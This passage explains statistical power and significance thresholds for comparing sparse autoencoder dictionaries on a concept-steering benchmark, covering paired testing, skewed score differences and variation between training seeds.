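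The comparison can't reliably detect a true difference as small as the threshold. If the true difference were exactly 11.7 points, about half of all such experiments would miss it. An 80% chance of detection would require a true difference of about 16.5 points. SAEScientist-Bench itself would be slightly less sensitive because its 20 tasks cover only 17 concepts, and counting each concept once raises the threshold to 12.9 points.

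Testing both dictionaries on the same concepts can nearly halve the threshold, because some concepts are hard to steer in any dictionary and subtracting the scores removes this shared difficulty. Suppose each dictionary's scores have a standard deviation of 35 points across concepts, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.74. The differences then have a standard deviation of 25, which gives the threshold of 11.7. If researchers tested each dictionary on a separate set of 20 concepts, the threshold would be 22.4. This is another reason to be cautious about comparing SAE results on Stack Exchange tags with LoRA results on other concepts.

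The formula assumes that the differences are roughly bell-shaped, but differences in steering scores often aren't, because many features either work or do nothing. If two dictionaries tie on 16 concepts and the first wins by 55 points on the other four, the mean difference is 11 points, with a standard deviation of 22.6. That mean is above the formula's significance threshold of 10.6, but only four concepts separate the dictionaries. If each of those four were equally likely to favour either dictionary, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all four favoured the same one. Publishing the difference for every concept would let readers spot such cases.

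A significant result still applies only to the two dictionaries tested. To claim that one SAE design is better than another, researchers have to train each design several times, since a new seed can change the features and the ranking. They can average each dictionary's scores over the concepts and treat that average as a single observation. With three dictionaries per design, the threshold is again 2.27 times the standard deviation, now taken between training runs. If that standard deviation were 5 points, the designs would have to differ by about 11 points, however many concepts the reference set contained.
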